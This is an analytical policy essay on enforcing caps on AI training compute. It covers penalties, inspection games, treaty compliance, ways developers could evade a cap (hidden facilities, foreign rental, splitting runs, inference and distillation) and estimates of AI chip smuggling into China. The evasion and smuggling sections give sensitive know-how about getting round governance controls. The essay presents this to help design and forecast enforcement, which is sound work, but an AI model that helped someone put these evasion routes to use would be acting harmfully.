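Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for them (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*).

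Neither law punishes a company for training too large a model. The EU can fine a company for breaching the Act's existing duties, for example by giving the Commission misleading information or refusing it access to a model for evaluation. California can penalize a developer for failing to publish required documents or report incidents, making false statements that the law forbids, or breaching its own safety framework.

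Californian legislators have considered larger penalties. The maximum in SB 53 fell from $10 million to $1 million during the bill's passage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

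The table shows the effect each maximum penalty would have if a legislature copied it into a compute cap. The hypothetical developer has a turnover of $50 billion, spends $1 billion on compute for the run, gains $2 billion from the run and faces a 30% chance of punishment.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $0.3 million |
| SB 53 before amendment | $10 million | $3 million |
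| SB 1047, first violation | $100 million | $30 million |
| SB 1047, later violation | $300 million | $90 million |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | $450 million |
| Needed to deter | over $6.7 billion | over $2 billion |

The $1 million fine would be large enough to deter this developer only if prosecutors proved more than 6,600 separate violations. The EU fine would not deter the developer even if punishment were certain, because $1.5 billion is less than $2 billion.

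SB 1047 tied the penalty to the size of the run. That makes sense for a cap, since a larger run probably brings a larger gain, but in this example the penalty would have to be nearly seven times the cost of the compute.

### Penalties that are not fines

**Loss of chips** could hurt a developer more than any fine in the table. If a year without new chips would cost it $8 billion in profit, a 30% chance of that is an expected loss of $2.4 billion, more than the $2 billion gain. Governments could make the threat credible because so few companies produce advanced chips. But it deters only developers that still have a supply to lose. The US already denies Chinese companies its best chips, so it can only threaten to cut off the ones they still get.

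**Criminal liability** applies to individuals, who usually receive only a small part of the company's gain. Becker converts a prison sentence into money by adding the prisoner's lost earnings to the value they place on freedom. An engineer who expects a $1 million bonus from the forbidden run, and faces a 30% chance of prison, should refuse if avoiding the sentence is worth more than $3.3 million to them. At the same odds, a founder who expects to gain $200 million should refuse only if avoiding it is worth more than $667 million. Prison might therefore deter the staff a founder needs even if it doesn't deter the founder. The Sanders–Casar bill would jail violators, according to Stan. The threat is much weaker for staff working on their own government's orders.

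Sanctions are the usual proposal for punishing states. Chayes and Chayes consider them costly, difficult to organise and of doubtful effect. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) cites their observation that sanctions usually work better against poor and politically weak countries. The states with the most AI chips are neither poor nor politically weak, so an analyst should weight any threatened sanctions on the US or China by the probability that other countries would actually impose them.

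**Withdrawal by the other parties** can punish a violation without a court. Downs and colleagues model two states that agree to lower their tariffs from 100%. If one cheats, the other suspends the agreement for a set time. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to deter cheating on a 5% tariff cut. Even the threat of permanent suspension cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as the cuts get deeper. In their model, the violator must lose at least as much from the punishment as it could gain from the violation, but the punishment need not match the harm done to anyone else.

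The result depends on how much the states care about the future. In the model, a benefit next year is worth 95% of the same benefit now, so losing a yearly benefit forever, starting next year, is as bad as losing 19 times that benefit now. A government that expects the AI race to be over soon might value next year's benefit at only 50%, and the same permanent loss would then be only as bad as losing one year's benefit now. Withdrawal is therefore a weak threat against the governments most convinced that AI will bring a decisive advantage, and carrying it out would also end the cap.

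A state that has signed a compute cap can still have more to lose from exceeding it than a state with the same ambitions that never joined. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Without the treaty, they argue, the US would have answered a Soviet defence system with some limited countermeasure, but building the same system in breach of the treaty would have provoked "a hostile reaction across the board".

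### How often to cheat and how often to look

Becker's condition takes the chance of punishment as given, but inspectors and developers each adjust to what they expect the other to do. Game theorists call this an inspection game. They began studying such games in the 1960s for arms control and later applied them to auditing and environmental monitoring (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002, *Inspection games*).

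A simple version has one developer and one inspectorate:

- The developer gains $2 billion from a violation and pays $8 billion if inspectors find it.
- An inspection costs $100 million and always finds a violation if there is one.
- Finding a violation spares the inspectorate's government $1 billion of harm.

If the developer never cheated, the inspectorate would be wasting $100 million on each visit and would stop inspecting, so the developer could then cheat safely. If the developer always cheated, the inspectorate would always inspect, and cheating would no longer benefit the developer. Neither side can therefore settle on "always" or "never", and in the stable outcome both act unpredictably.

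The developer is indifferent between cheating and complying when the inspection rate times $8 billion equals $2 billion, which gives an inspection rate of 25%. The inspectorate is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the cheating rate times $1 billion equals $100 million, which gives a cheating rate of 10%. The 10% can also stand for the share of companies in this position that cheat, so the result is useful even if no company chooses at random.

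The penalty affects the inspection rate but not the cheating rate. Doubling it to $16 billion lets the inspectorate halve its inspection rate to 12.5%, while cheating stays at 10%. Halving the cost of an inspection, or doubling the harm that the government expects to avoid by finding a violation, cuts cheating to 5%. A government that put the harm from a forbidden run at $100 billion would inspect so readily that cheating would fall to 0.1%.

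The inspectorate can do better by committing in advance to an inspection rate, which Avenhaus and colleagues call leadership. If it announces that it will inspect 26% of the time and the developer believes it, the developer no longer gains by cheating and complies. The inspectorate must keep spending money on inspections that find no violations. Politicians are likely to cut that budget after a few quiet years, so a cap's drafters could fix the inspection rate in law and fund the inspections for several years at a time.

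Real inspections also miss violations. If each one finds a violation only 60% of the time, the inspection rate has to rise from 25% to about 42%. If the only penalty were a fine of at most $1.5 billion, no inspection rate would deter this developer.

### Why states keep their treaties

All of this assumes that violators act on calculation, but Chayes and Chayes doubt that most treaty breaches happen that way. They start from the lawyer Louis Henkin's well-known claim that almost all nations keep almost all their obligations almost all of the time, and they concede that nobody has supplied evidence for it. Even Iraq's compliance would be hard to score, because Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia.

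They nonetheless assume that states tend to comply. Governments don't have time to recalculate the value of every promise, so officials follow the rules out of routine, and anyone who proposes an open breach has to persuade the others. States also negotiate treaties that suit them, and they generally feel obliged to keep their word.

On this view, breaches mostly come from ambiguous wording, weak administration and the time it takes to change an economy. Four years after the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption as required. Most of those that had not reported were developing countries that couldn't do so without technical help. Chayes and Chayes therefore favour clearer rules, assistance and openness over punishment, and would judge a treaty by whether overall compliance is acceptable rather than perfect.

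Downs and colleagues agree that compliance is usually high, but they attribute this to how little treaties require. They compare states to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than before because it switches to easier music. The important measure is a treaty's depth, or how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. For example, the first US–Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze long-range missile launchers at existing levels, and the second would have let the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50–70%. Most of the emissions cuts credited to the Montreal Protocol came before states ratified it.

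As trade agreements became deeper, their enforcement became stronger. Members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade used sanctions only once. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, authorises retaliation automatically unless every member objects.

The START treaty is hard to explain under this theory, because it cut US and Soviet strategic warheads by about 40% with no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so the old trend is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty. That is plausible, but one could use the same argument to reclassify almost any deep, well-kept treaty as shallow after the fact.

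For a demanding compute cap, the two accounts predict different failures. If Chayes and Chayes are right, most problems will be disputes over whether fine-tuning counts towards the limit, a lack of ministry engineers who can inspect a data centre, and missed deadlines. They also expect that essential parties may refuse to sign strict rules if they doubt that others will comply, which would probably lead to a looser cap.

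If Downs and colleagues are right, developers are more tempted to deliberately violate a cap the further it falls below what they want to train. A cap of 10^27 FLOP in spring 2025 would have had nearly perfect compliance because almost nobody was ready to exceed it. An analyst could therefore infer very little from it about compliance with a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

The incentive to exceed a fixed cap also grows each year. If the largest runs without a cap would start at 100 times the limit and grow fourfold a year, they would reach 1,600 times the limit after two years. A penalty that deterred everyone at the start might then be too small, so a forecast should estimate compliance for each year.

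Downs and colleagues' account fits frontier developers better, because these developers understand the rule, have the staff to follow it and badly want the training runs it forbids. Chayes and Chayes's account probably fits most countries, which have few chips and no plans for a frontier model. An average compliance rate from past treaties would mix the two groups.

### Forecasting actor by actor

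The analyst starts by listing everyone who could exceed the cap during the period, including government agencies. For each, the analyst estimates the gain from a forbidden run, the means to carry it out, and the exposure, meaning how much the enforcers could take away and how likely they are to do it. The table gives typical entries for an international cap.

| Actor | Gain | Means | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
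| Leading US developer | Profit and position in the market | Owns or rents enough chips already | High: staff, customers and assets are within reach of US courts |
| Leading Chinese developer | The same, plus a chance to catch up | Fewer and weaker chips | Depends almost entirely on whether Beijing joins and enforces |
| Security agency of a member state | Military or intelligence advantage | Could requisition private chips | Low at home; other states could withdraw or impose sanctions |
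| Small company renting chips | Investment and publicity | Enough for a low cap only | Few assets to fine, but staff could go to prison |

The analyst can drop actors without the means, however much they would like to cheat.

With the president opposed to a slowdown and the Sanders–Casar bill given long odds, it would be hard to defend more than a 5% chance that the US adopts a binding cap during 2027. Most evaluations, though, estimate what a cap would do if governments adopted it. If the US had adopted one, some event would probably have led it to do so, perhaps a serious accident, and the same event would make other governments and companies more willing to comply. The compliance forecast should assume those conditions rather than today's politics.

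An estimate of compliance needs a range of values for each actor. Take a large developer whose gain from cheating could be $1, $2 or $4 billion, whose chance of punishment could be 15%, 30% or 50%, and whose total penalty, including lost chips, could be $3, $6 or $12 billion. With the middle values, the expected penalty is $1.8 billion and the gain is $2 billion, so the developer would narrowly choose to cheat. Reporting only this result would be misleading, because ten of the 27 possible combinations would deter the developer.

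If all the combinations are equally likely, calculation alone gives a 37% chance of compliance. The true figure is probably higher, because routine and respect for the law keep many companies from breaking rules even when doing so would be profitable, and because engineers may refuse to take part. It could be lower if the company's leaders underestimate the chance of getting caught. An analyst might reasonably use a range of 35% to 85% for this developer and explain which judgments led them to depart from 37%.

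In the same grid, the penalty would deter the developer in six of the nine remaining combinations if legislators guaranteed it at $12 billion, but in only one if they left it at $3 billion.

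## Ways to exceed a cap and what each costs

An actor may be able to exceed a cap by one route but not another. A security agency with its own chips could train in secret, while a start-up without any would have to rent them. Some routes break the rule, but others comply with its wording and still produce something as capable as a forbidden model. Better inspection would not stop the routes that comply.

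| Route | What it needs | Added cost | Scale it can reach | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden facility | Chips, power, trusted staff | High, partly in lost time | Hundreds or thousands of chips, perhaps more for a state | Purchases, electricity use, building work, staff |
| Renting in a state outside the cap | Money and a willing provider | Low | As many chips as providers there own | Contracts, payments and usage records, many of them abroad |
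| Dividing work among cloud providers | Accounts with several providers | Low | A frontier run, if providers don't compare records | Customer and usage records at each provider |
| More inference | A legal model and chips to run it | 100 to 1,000 times the compute per answer | Equivalent to about 100 times the training compute | Heavy chip use for each answer |
| Distillation | Access to a stronger model | Low | Equivalent to about ten times the training compute | Mass queries to the stronger model, training data |

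### Hidden facilities

The chips for a hidden run can be surprisingly cheap. About 630 H100s running at half their rated speed complete 10^25 FLOP in a year, and they would cost about $20 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give. A run of 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take 6,300 chips and about $200 million. These figures exclude the building, power supply and network, but they show that a low cap costs much less to break than a high one.

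Hiding the chips adds to the cost. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) conclude in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that only a well-resourced state could train on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, that doing so would be very expensive and take a long time, and that hidden sites on land are more likely. There seems to be no general estimate of the cost of concealment, so an analyst has to try a range of values. Even if secrecy made the 630 chips five times as expensive, the $100 million total would be small beside the $2 billion gain in the earlier example, so a large developer would worry more about getting caught than about the expense.

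Staff might report a project that exceeds the cap. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a site with 630 would have one every three or four days. A small team could handle that, and would include fewer people who might report the project.

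Outsiders also don't know where many chips are. Of the 4.5 million frontier chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a particular company, it attributes 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten infer that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. A hidden site with 6,300 chips would need less than 1% of a million such chips, and its operator could also turn to smugglers.

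Governments have more options than companies. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, or refuse to open military data centres that already contain them. A forecast therefore shouldn't assume that a state will have no chips when the cap takes effect.

Spreading a training run over many small sites raises its cost but weakens any rule that relies on finding large sites. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would concentrate on tracking chips.

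### Renting abroad

A developer that rents chips avoids construction costs. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that a 10^26 run costs around $100 million, which implies about $10 million for 10^25. If a provider in a country outside the cap charged double for the smaller run, the extra $10 million would hardly matter to a developer expecting to gain $2 billion. The supply of chips in those countries is a more serious limit.

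Training abroad is lawful displacement if the cap covers only data centres on a member's territory, but doing it secretly is evasion if the cap also covers what the member's companies do elsewhere. Scher and colleagues would require each state to stop "any entity within its jurisdiction" from exceeding the cap. That wording seems to cover a domestic company that rents foreign chips, but lawyers could dispute whether it covers the company's foreign subsidiary.

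A developer that rents chips abroad creates contracts, payments and usage records, but the foreign provider may have no duty to share its copies of them. Investigators would then have to rely on bank records and staff at home. Members could also restrict chip sales to states outside the cap, as the draft agreement proposes, so that the chips available for rent there gradually became outdated.

Under the draft, outsiders could keep renting chips inside member states, but inspectors would monitor the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest banning such rentals if monitoring proves insufficient.

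### Dividing work among providers

A developer could also divide a forbidden training run among several cloud accounts or companies, so that each provider sees an amount below the limit. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to splitting a large bank transaction to avoid a reporting requirement. Dividing the run can cost little because the training itself may barely change.

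Regulators could probably detect a developer exceeding the cap on rented cloud hardware. Cloud companies already record which hardware a customer reserves, for how long, and how much data moves in and out, and they know who is paying. Fewer than ten providers can host a frontier run, so comparing their records should be manageable. Providers currently do this only in part, and governments in different countries would have to agree on a common system. This conclusion is based on scenarios worked through on paper and hasn't been tested in a trial with real customers.

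Two of the assumptions are weaker under a strict cap. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only 1,000 H100s for 23 days, so many more than ten companies could host one. Seferis and Fist also count detection as effective if it forces a developer to spend three years or more on a run that normally takes about 100 days, because the rest of the field will have moved ahead by then. But a cap is meant to prevent that progress, so a model that arrives three years late could still be the most capable in the world.

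### Stages the rule does not count

Early compute rules left unclear whether some kinds of training counted towards their thresholds. President Biden's executive order, for instance, did not specify whether fine-tuning did. Pistillo and Villalobos also discuss model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it. This saves between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch.

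Legislators can close most of this gap by counting all the training in a model's history. The EU AI Act already uses a cumulative total that includes fine-tuning. Even a 76% saving makes a given amount of compute only about four times as effective, so cautious regulators could set the cap at a quarter of the level.

Inference, which means running a trained model to get answers, is a bigger problem. A developer can improve the answers without more training by letting the model reason longer or having it make many attempts and choosing the best. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute per request can usually make up for about 100 times less training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, well below the House bill's limit, could then perform roughly like one trained with 10^26.

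The benefit usually levels off after that. Mathematics and coding are exceptions, where 100,000 to a million times more inference may replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training. A computer can often check a calculation or test a program, which probably explains why a very large number of attempts remains useful.

This estimate relies on a 2023 analysis by Villalobos and David Atkinson, which predates models trained specifically to reason at length. No newer general figure seems to have replaced it, but later work has clarified when extra inference can substitute for extra training. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which a system generates several answers and a scorer chooses between them. In this model, extra inference does better than extra training if the scorer is good and the task is easy enough, but its advantage shrinks as tasks get harder.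 Assuming a hundredfold substitution would therefore be risky for research problems on which even experts struggle to recognise a good answer.

A developer pays for training once but for inference with every answer. Suppose an ordinary answer from the small model costs a tenth of a cent, and an answer with 1,000 times the inference compute costs $1. A model with 100 times the training compute would need about ten times as much inference compute as the small model for an ordinary answer, which would cost one cent. By using the small model with extra inference, the developer saves about $99 million on training and pays 99 cents more per answer, so it spends less overall until it has produced 100 million answers. A popular chatbot would pass that number quickly, but a team using the model for cyberattacks or AI research might never reach it.

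Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of inference might be feasible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. That depends on how many answers somebody needs. A model with 10^11 parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to generate a 1,000-token answer. An answer that needs 1,000 times as many operations would take one H100 at half speed almost seven minutes. The 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored could therefore produce about 3,500 such answers a day, enough to work on a few hard problems but not to replace a large research company.

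One possible response is to count inference too. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute as a rough measure of capability. If 1,000 times more inference is worth 100 times more training, each tenfold increase in inference would count two-thirds as much as a tenfold increase in training.

This would measure capability better but would be much harder to enforce. An inspector can add up the compute for a planned training run before it starts, but users choose how much inference to buy for as long as the model exists. Monitoring also depends on distinguishing training from inference. Scher and colleagues note that low-bandwidth connections between chips currently allow inference but not training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this distinction may become unreliable as training and inference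 converge, and finds no comprehensive framework for governing inference compute.

### Distillation

Distillation, which Chinese labs already use to follow US ones, can also help a developer stay under a cap. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that training a student model on a teacher's outputs can cut the compute needed for a given capability by up to about a factor of ten. The results they cite vary a lot, with the best distilled models in one comparison using 60% less compute and another project reporting a fiftyfold reduction.

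A distilled model usually ends up no more capable than the model it learned from, so distillation mostly helps developers catch up. After a cap takes effect, they could still distill models trained before it or foreign models it doesn't cover. Neither would require a new training run above the limit, and neither would break the cap unless it mentions distillation.

A developer could also train a teacher model illegally, keep it secret, and sell a student model whose own training stayed under the cap. This makes a hidden facility more valuable, because its owner could profit from the illegal run without revealing the teacher. An estimate of the gain from cheating should include sales of the student.

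Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two changes to reporting thresholds that legislators could adapt to a cap. The first would treat a distilled model as over the limit whenever its teacher was, and the second would set a limit ten times lower for distilled models. Under a cap, the first rule would also ban many harmless small models that learned from larger ones trained before the cap. The lower limit would spare some of them, but a developer that hid its teacher model would presumably also hide that the lower limit applied.

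The draft by Scher and colleagues requires developers to submit all the data and code for any run above 10^22 FLOP, so inspectors might recognise large amounts of text generated by another model, which would be evidence of distillation. That model's owner may also notice a customer sending it enormous numbers of queries.

Savings from distillation and inference may overlap, so a tenfold saving from one and a 100-fold saving from the other don't necessarily mean that a cap of 10^24 FLOP permits everything that once took 10^27.

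### Lawful erosion

As algorithms improve, a fixed cap permits more capable models. This is neither evasion nor displacement, and an analyst who counted it as non-compliance would recommend more inspectors when the cap needs to be lower.

If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor r each year, the time for a tenfold fall is:

years = log 10 ÷ log r

Barnett reports estimates of r from 3 to 60. The lowest comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. The table adds two values in between.

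| Yearly fall | Time for a tenfold fall | What 10^25 FLOP could achieve after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | What takes 9 × 10^25 today |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | What takes 3.6 × 10^26 today |
| 16 times | 10 months | What takes 2.6 × 10^27 today |
| 60 times | 7 months | What takes 3.6 × 10^28 today |

The earlier estimate that perfect compliance with a fixed cap could delay a capability by at most two years assumed the threefold fall. With the figure in the bottom row, the same cap would delay the same capability by only seven months. This uncertainty could easily matter more than whether compliance is 80% or 90%.

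Researchers can estimate r by looking for newer models that match older ones with less training compute, a method that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses to check its own results. The paper had too little data on starting models of different sizes to analyse whether progress depends on scale, so a rate measured near the frontier may not apply to runs of 10^24 FLOP. Some of the measured fall in training compute may also come from distillation, in which case the fall would slow once a cap prevented anyone from training better teacher models.

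A cap might also slow gains in algorithmic efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. One was the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and the other was a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more as training runs get larger, so much of what looks like steady progress may have come from rising compute budgets. The estimate involves extrapolation, but it suggests that progress could slow considerably if a cap stopped runs from growing.

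Evidence in the other direction comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, which examined 36 innovations behind the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, or under a cap equal to the total compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. Nine needed a negligible number of operations. However, the compute needed for the others was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and on that trend the typical innovation would need 10^24 FLOP by 2028. A strict cap could then start to hinder innovation. The study covers only published experiments, so it misses the compute spent on failures. It also can't show how researchers would adapt if compute became scarce.

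These findings are compatible, because an idea can take little compute to discover and still bring its largest benefits in big training runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found some innovations that helped at every scale and others that made small models worse but worked better as models grew. It concludes that hardware restrictions may slow progress but can't stop it. If a cap halved the pace of progress on a logarithmic scale, a threefold yearly fall would become a 1.7-fold one, and a tenfold fall would take 4.2 years instead of 2.1.

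AI systems that can do research might cancel this out. A cap on training leaves developers free to run existing models, so they could use the chips barred from larger training runs to have those models improve algorithms instead. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since regulators can't make people forget a published method.

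### A weakening proxy

Inference, distillation and better algorithms all weaken the link between training compute and capability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that this undermines laws that rely on that link. Companies were reportedly disappointed with their largest pretraining runs, perhaps because good training text was running out, while models that reasoned for longer kept improving. If that continued, more companies could reach the frontier by different methods, and a threshold based on pretraining would miss some of them. Caputo wants regulators to require more transparency and to monitor data, inference compute and algorithmic innovation as well. He wrote in January 2025 and acknowledged that others disputed whether pretraining had stalled.

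Scher and colleagues accept much of the criticism, but they see compute as the available proxy until someone can predict a model's capabilities before training. Caputo's alternatives are better suited to reporting laws, which can apply after a model exists. His argument is also weaker against a cap paired with chip controls, because large-scale inference needs chips too.

It remains a good argument against writing a single fixed number into law. If compute needs fell threefold each year, regulators would have to cut a cap of 10^25 FLOP to about 10^24 within two years to compensate. The lower cap would cover many more developers, as well as smaller sites that are harder to find. Regulators would also have to act quickly if a new method suddenly reduced compute needs. The draft agreement lets the head of its technical body change the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses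 after 30 days unless the US and China approve it.

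## How a black market in AI chips forms

A developer that wants a hidden facility but has no spare chips must buy them from a seller who isn't allowed to supply them. US export controls have created a market like that, though no compute cap has. The US Commerce Department began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Chinese buyers have probably obtained several hundred thousand of them anyway.

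### The price gap and who earns it

Chinese companies want more computing power than they can legally buy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that Huawei would produce only about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027, even on very aggressive assumptions about Huawei's output. Some buyers therefore pay far more than Nvidia's price. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists cases from indictments and news reports. In one, about 2,000 chips worth roughly $50 million sold for $103 million, a markup of about 106%. In another, chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million, a markup of about 28%.

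Brokers, shell companies and insiders share that difference, and enforcement raises their costs. A smuggler who loses some chips to customs has to recover the loss from the chips that get through. If competition between smugglers removes any extra profit, then:

resale price = (purchase price + chance of being caught × penalty) ÷ (1 − chance of being caught)

Suppose a chip costs $30,000, the chance of being caught is 20%, and a caught smuggler loses the chip and pays a penalty worth $10,000. The smuggler has to charge $40,000 to break even. Doubling the chance to 40% raises that price to about $57,000. Transport, forged documents and bribes raise it further.

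An analyst can also use the formula to estimate the seizure risk that smugglers expect. A smuggler who sells at double the purchase price makes money as long as customs seizes fewer than half the chips. With a 28% markup, the limit is 22%. Smugglers presumably expect a risk below these limits, since the markup also has to cover their other costs.

Higher prices reduce smuggling only if buyers respond to them. Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Michael Grossman analyzed this problem in *The Market for Illegal Goods* (2006), using drugs as their main example. When demand responds little to price, stricter enforcement raises total spending on the illegal good, because buyers give up few units and pay more for the rest. In a competitive market, this spending covers suppliers' costs, including those of avoiding and suffering punishment, so the trade can use up more resources even as it shrinks. The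 table shows the effect of enforcement that raises the price by 20%.

| Fall in demand for a 1% rise in price | Change in chips sold | Change in total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −9% | +10% |
| 1% | −17% | none |
| 2% | −31% | −17% |

Nobody seems to have measured how demand for smuggled AI chips responds to price. A lab that spends a fixed budget on them would match the middle row. A lab that needs a certain number of chips to keep up with its rivals would be closer to the top row, and one that could easily rent chips abroad would be closer to the bottom row.

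The extra spending is less of a problem for the US government than it would be with drugs. The government wants to limit China's computing power, so 9% fewer chips is a modest success even if smugglers earn more. Money a Chinese lab spends on markups also can't buy more chips. But higher revenue gives smugglers more to spend on bribes and better forgeries.

Becker and his co-authors also show that a tax on a legal good can reduce consumption more than the best affordable enforcement of a ban, even if some producers go underground to avoid the tax. A tax on training compute might therefore be a reasonable alternative to a cap for harms that add up across runs, but a poor one if a single run could cause a catastrophe, because any developer willing to pay it could still train.

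### How many chips reached China

Smuggling seems to have started small. In 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) guessed that hundreds of restricted chips, or possibly a few thousand, would enter China that year. Its estimate for 2024 was about 140,000. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (CNAS, 2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand, while Epoch AI describes the 90% interval of the same estimate as 20,000 to 800,000.

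CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers disclosed their stock, the average was about 1,200 processors for a server listing and 400 for a card listing. These figures implied that around 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. CNAS's model multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each might sell in a year.

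Epoch AI estimated the total for 2024 and 2025 in two ways:

- **Chips leaving legal supply chains.** Epoch AI added up alleged cases, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced the figure for allegations that might be false or overstated, then increased it for cases nobody had discovered. The median result was 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.
- **Chips on sale in China.** Following CNAS, Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors by their sales, then added an allowance for chips that bypass these vendors. The median was 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

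Epoch AI combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the first because it includes indictments with specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The range is wide mostly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's median estimate is 25%, with an interval of 10% to 80%, though a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. The median is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling. If 150,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases reached China, the total would be 1.5 million at a detection rate of 10% and fewer than 190,000 at 80%.

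Epoch AI compares its results with those of CNAS and of Aqib Zakaria at ChinaTalk. The ranges in the table are 90% intervals.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
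| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates agree, but they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its vendor model from CNAS, so one mistake about Chinese vendors could affect all three. Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but countries' trade records also disagree for innocent reasons.

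Epoch AI's median estimate implies that about a third of China's computing power was smuggled. The alleged smuggling cases involve almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of what China bought legally or made at home, so legal purchases and domestic production total about 1.2 million. On that basis, the smuggled share is about 20% at the low end of Epoch AI's range and 57% at the high end. The Institute for Progress's figure of a fifth is lower than Epoch AI's median partly because its total also includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely.

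### From purchase to discovery

Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 over a scheme that they said ran for more than a year, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人*. In February 2025, two men in the server trade allegedly arranged to control a Japanese company and get it onto Nvidia's list of approved buyers. Nvidia and Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, forbid resale of their best machines and require buyers to declare the final user. Large orders also require a site visit.

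The two men allegedly got past these controls with help from a Super Micro employee, who explained the review process, and an Nvidia manager, who helped them obtain the servers. A distributor advanced the money, which hid its source, and others made it look as if the servers were running in Taiwan. Super Micro approved 130 servers and delivered them in January and March 2026. According to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), 74 reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia. Taiwanese customs stopped the other 56.

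Prosecutors say the two men made $21.2 million after paying for the 74 servers, or about $287,000 per server. If each server held eight processors, as is usual, the profit was about $36,000 per processor. Two Super Micro employees allegedly received bonuses of only about $63,000 and $84,000, and prosecutors want five years in prison for each. At a 30% chance of prison, the larger bonus would tempt only someone who would pay less than $280,000 to avoid the sentence. The employees may have thought the chance was much lower.

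Customs stopped 43% of the servers. If smugglers regularly lost that share and bore the loss themselves, they would need to sell the rest at about 1.8 times cost to break even. Epoch AI thinks resale prices may be 1.5 to two times the manufacturer's price, so the trade would barely be profitable. The seizure rate across the whole trade is probably much lower, given how many chips seem to get through.

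Taiwanese law also made the case harder to prosecute. CNA's *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* reports that exporting these chips to China in breach of US controls isn't a crime in Taiwan, so prosecutors charged eight of the nine with breach of trust and forging documents. Prosecutors haven't accused Nvidia as a company, and Super Micro says it isn't a target, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*.

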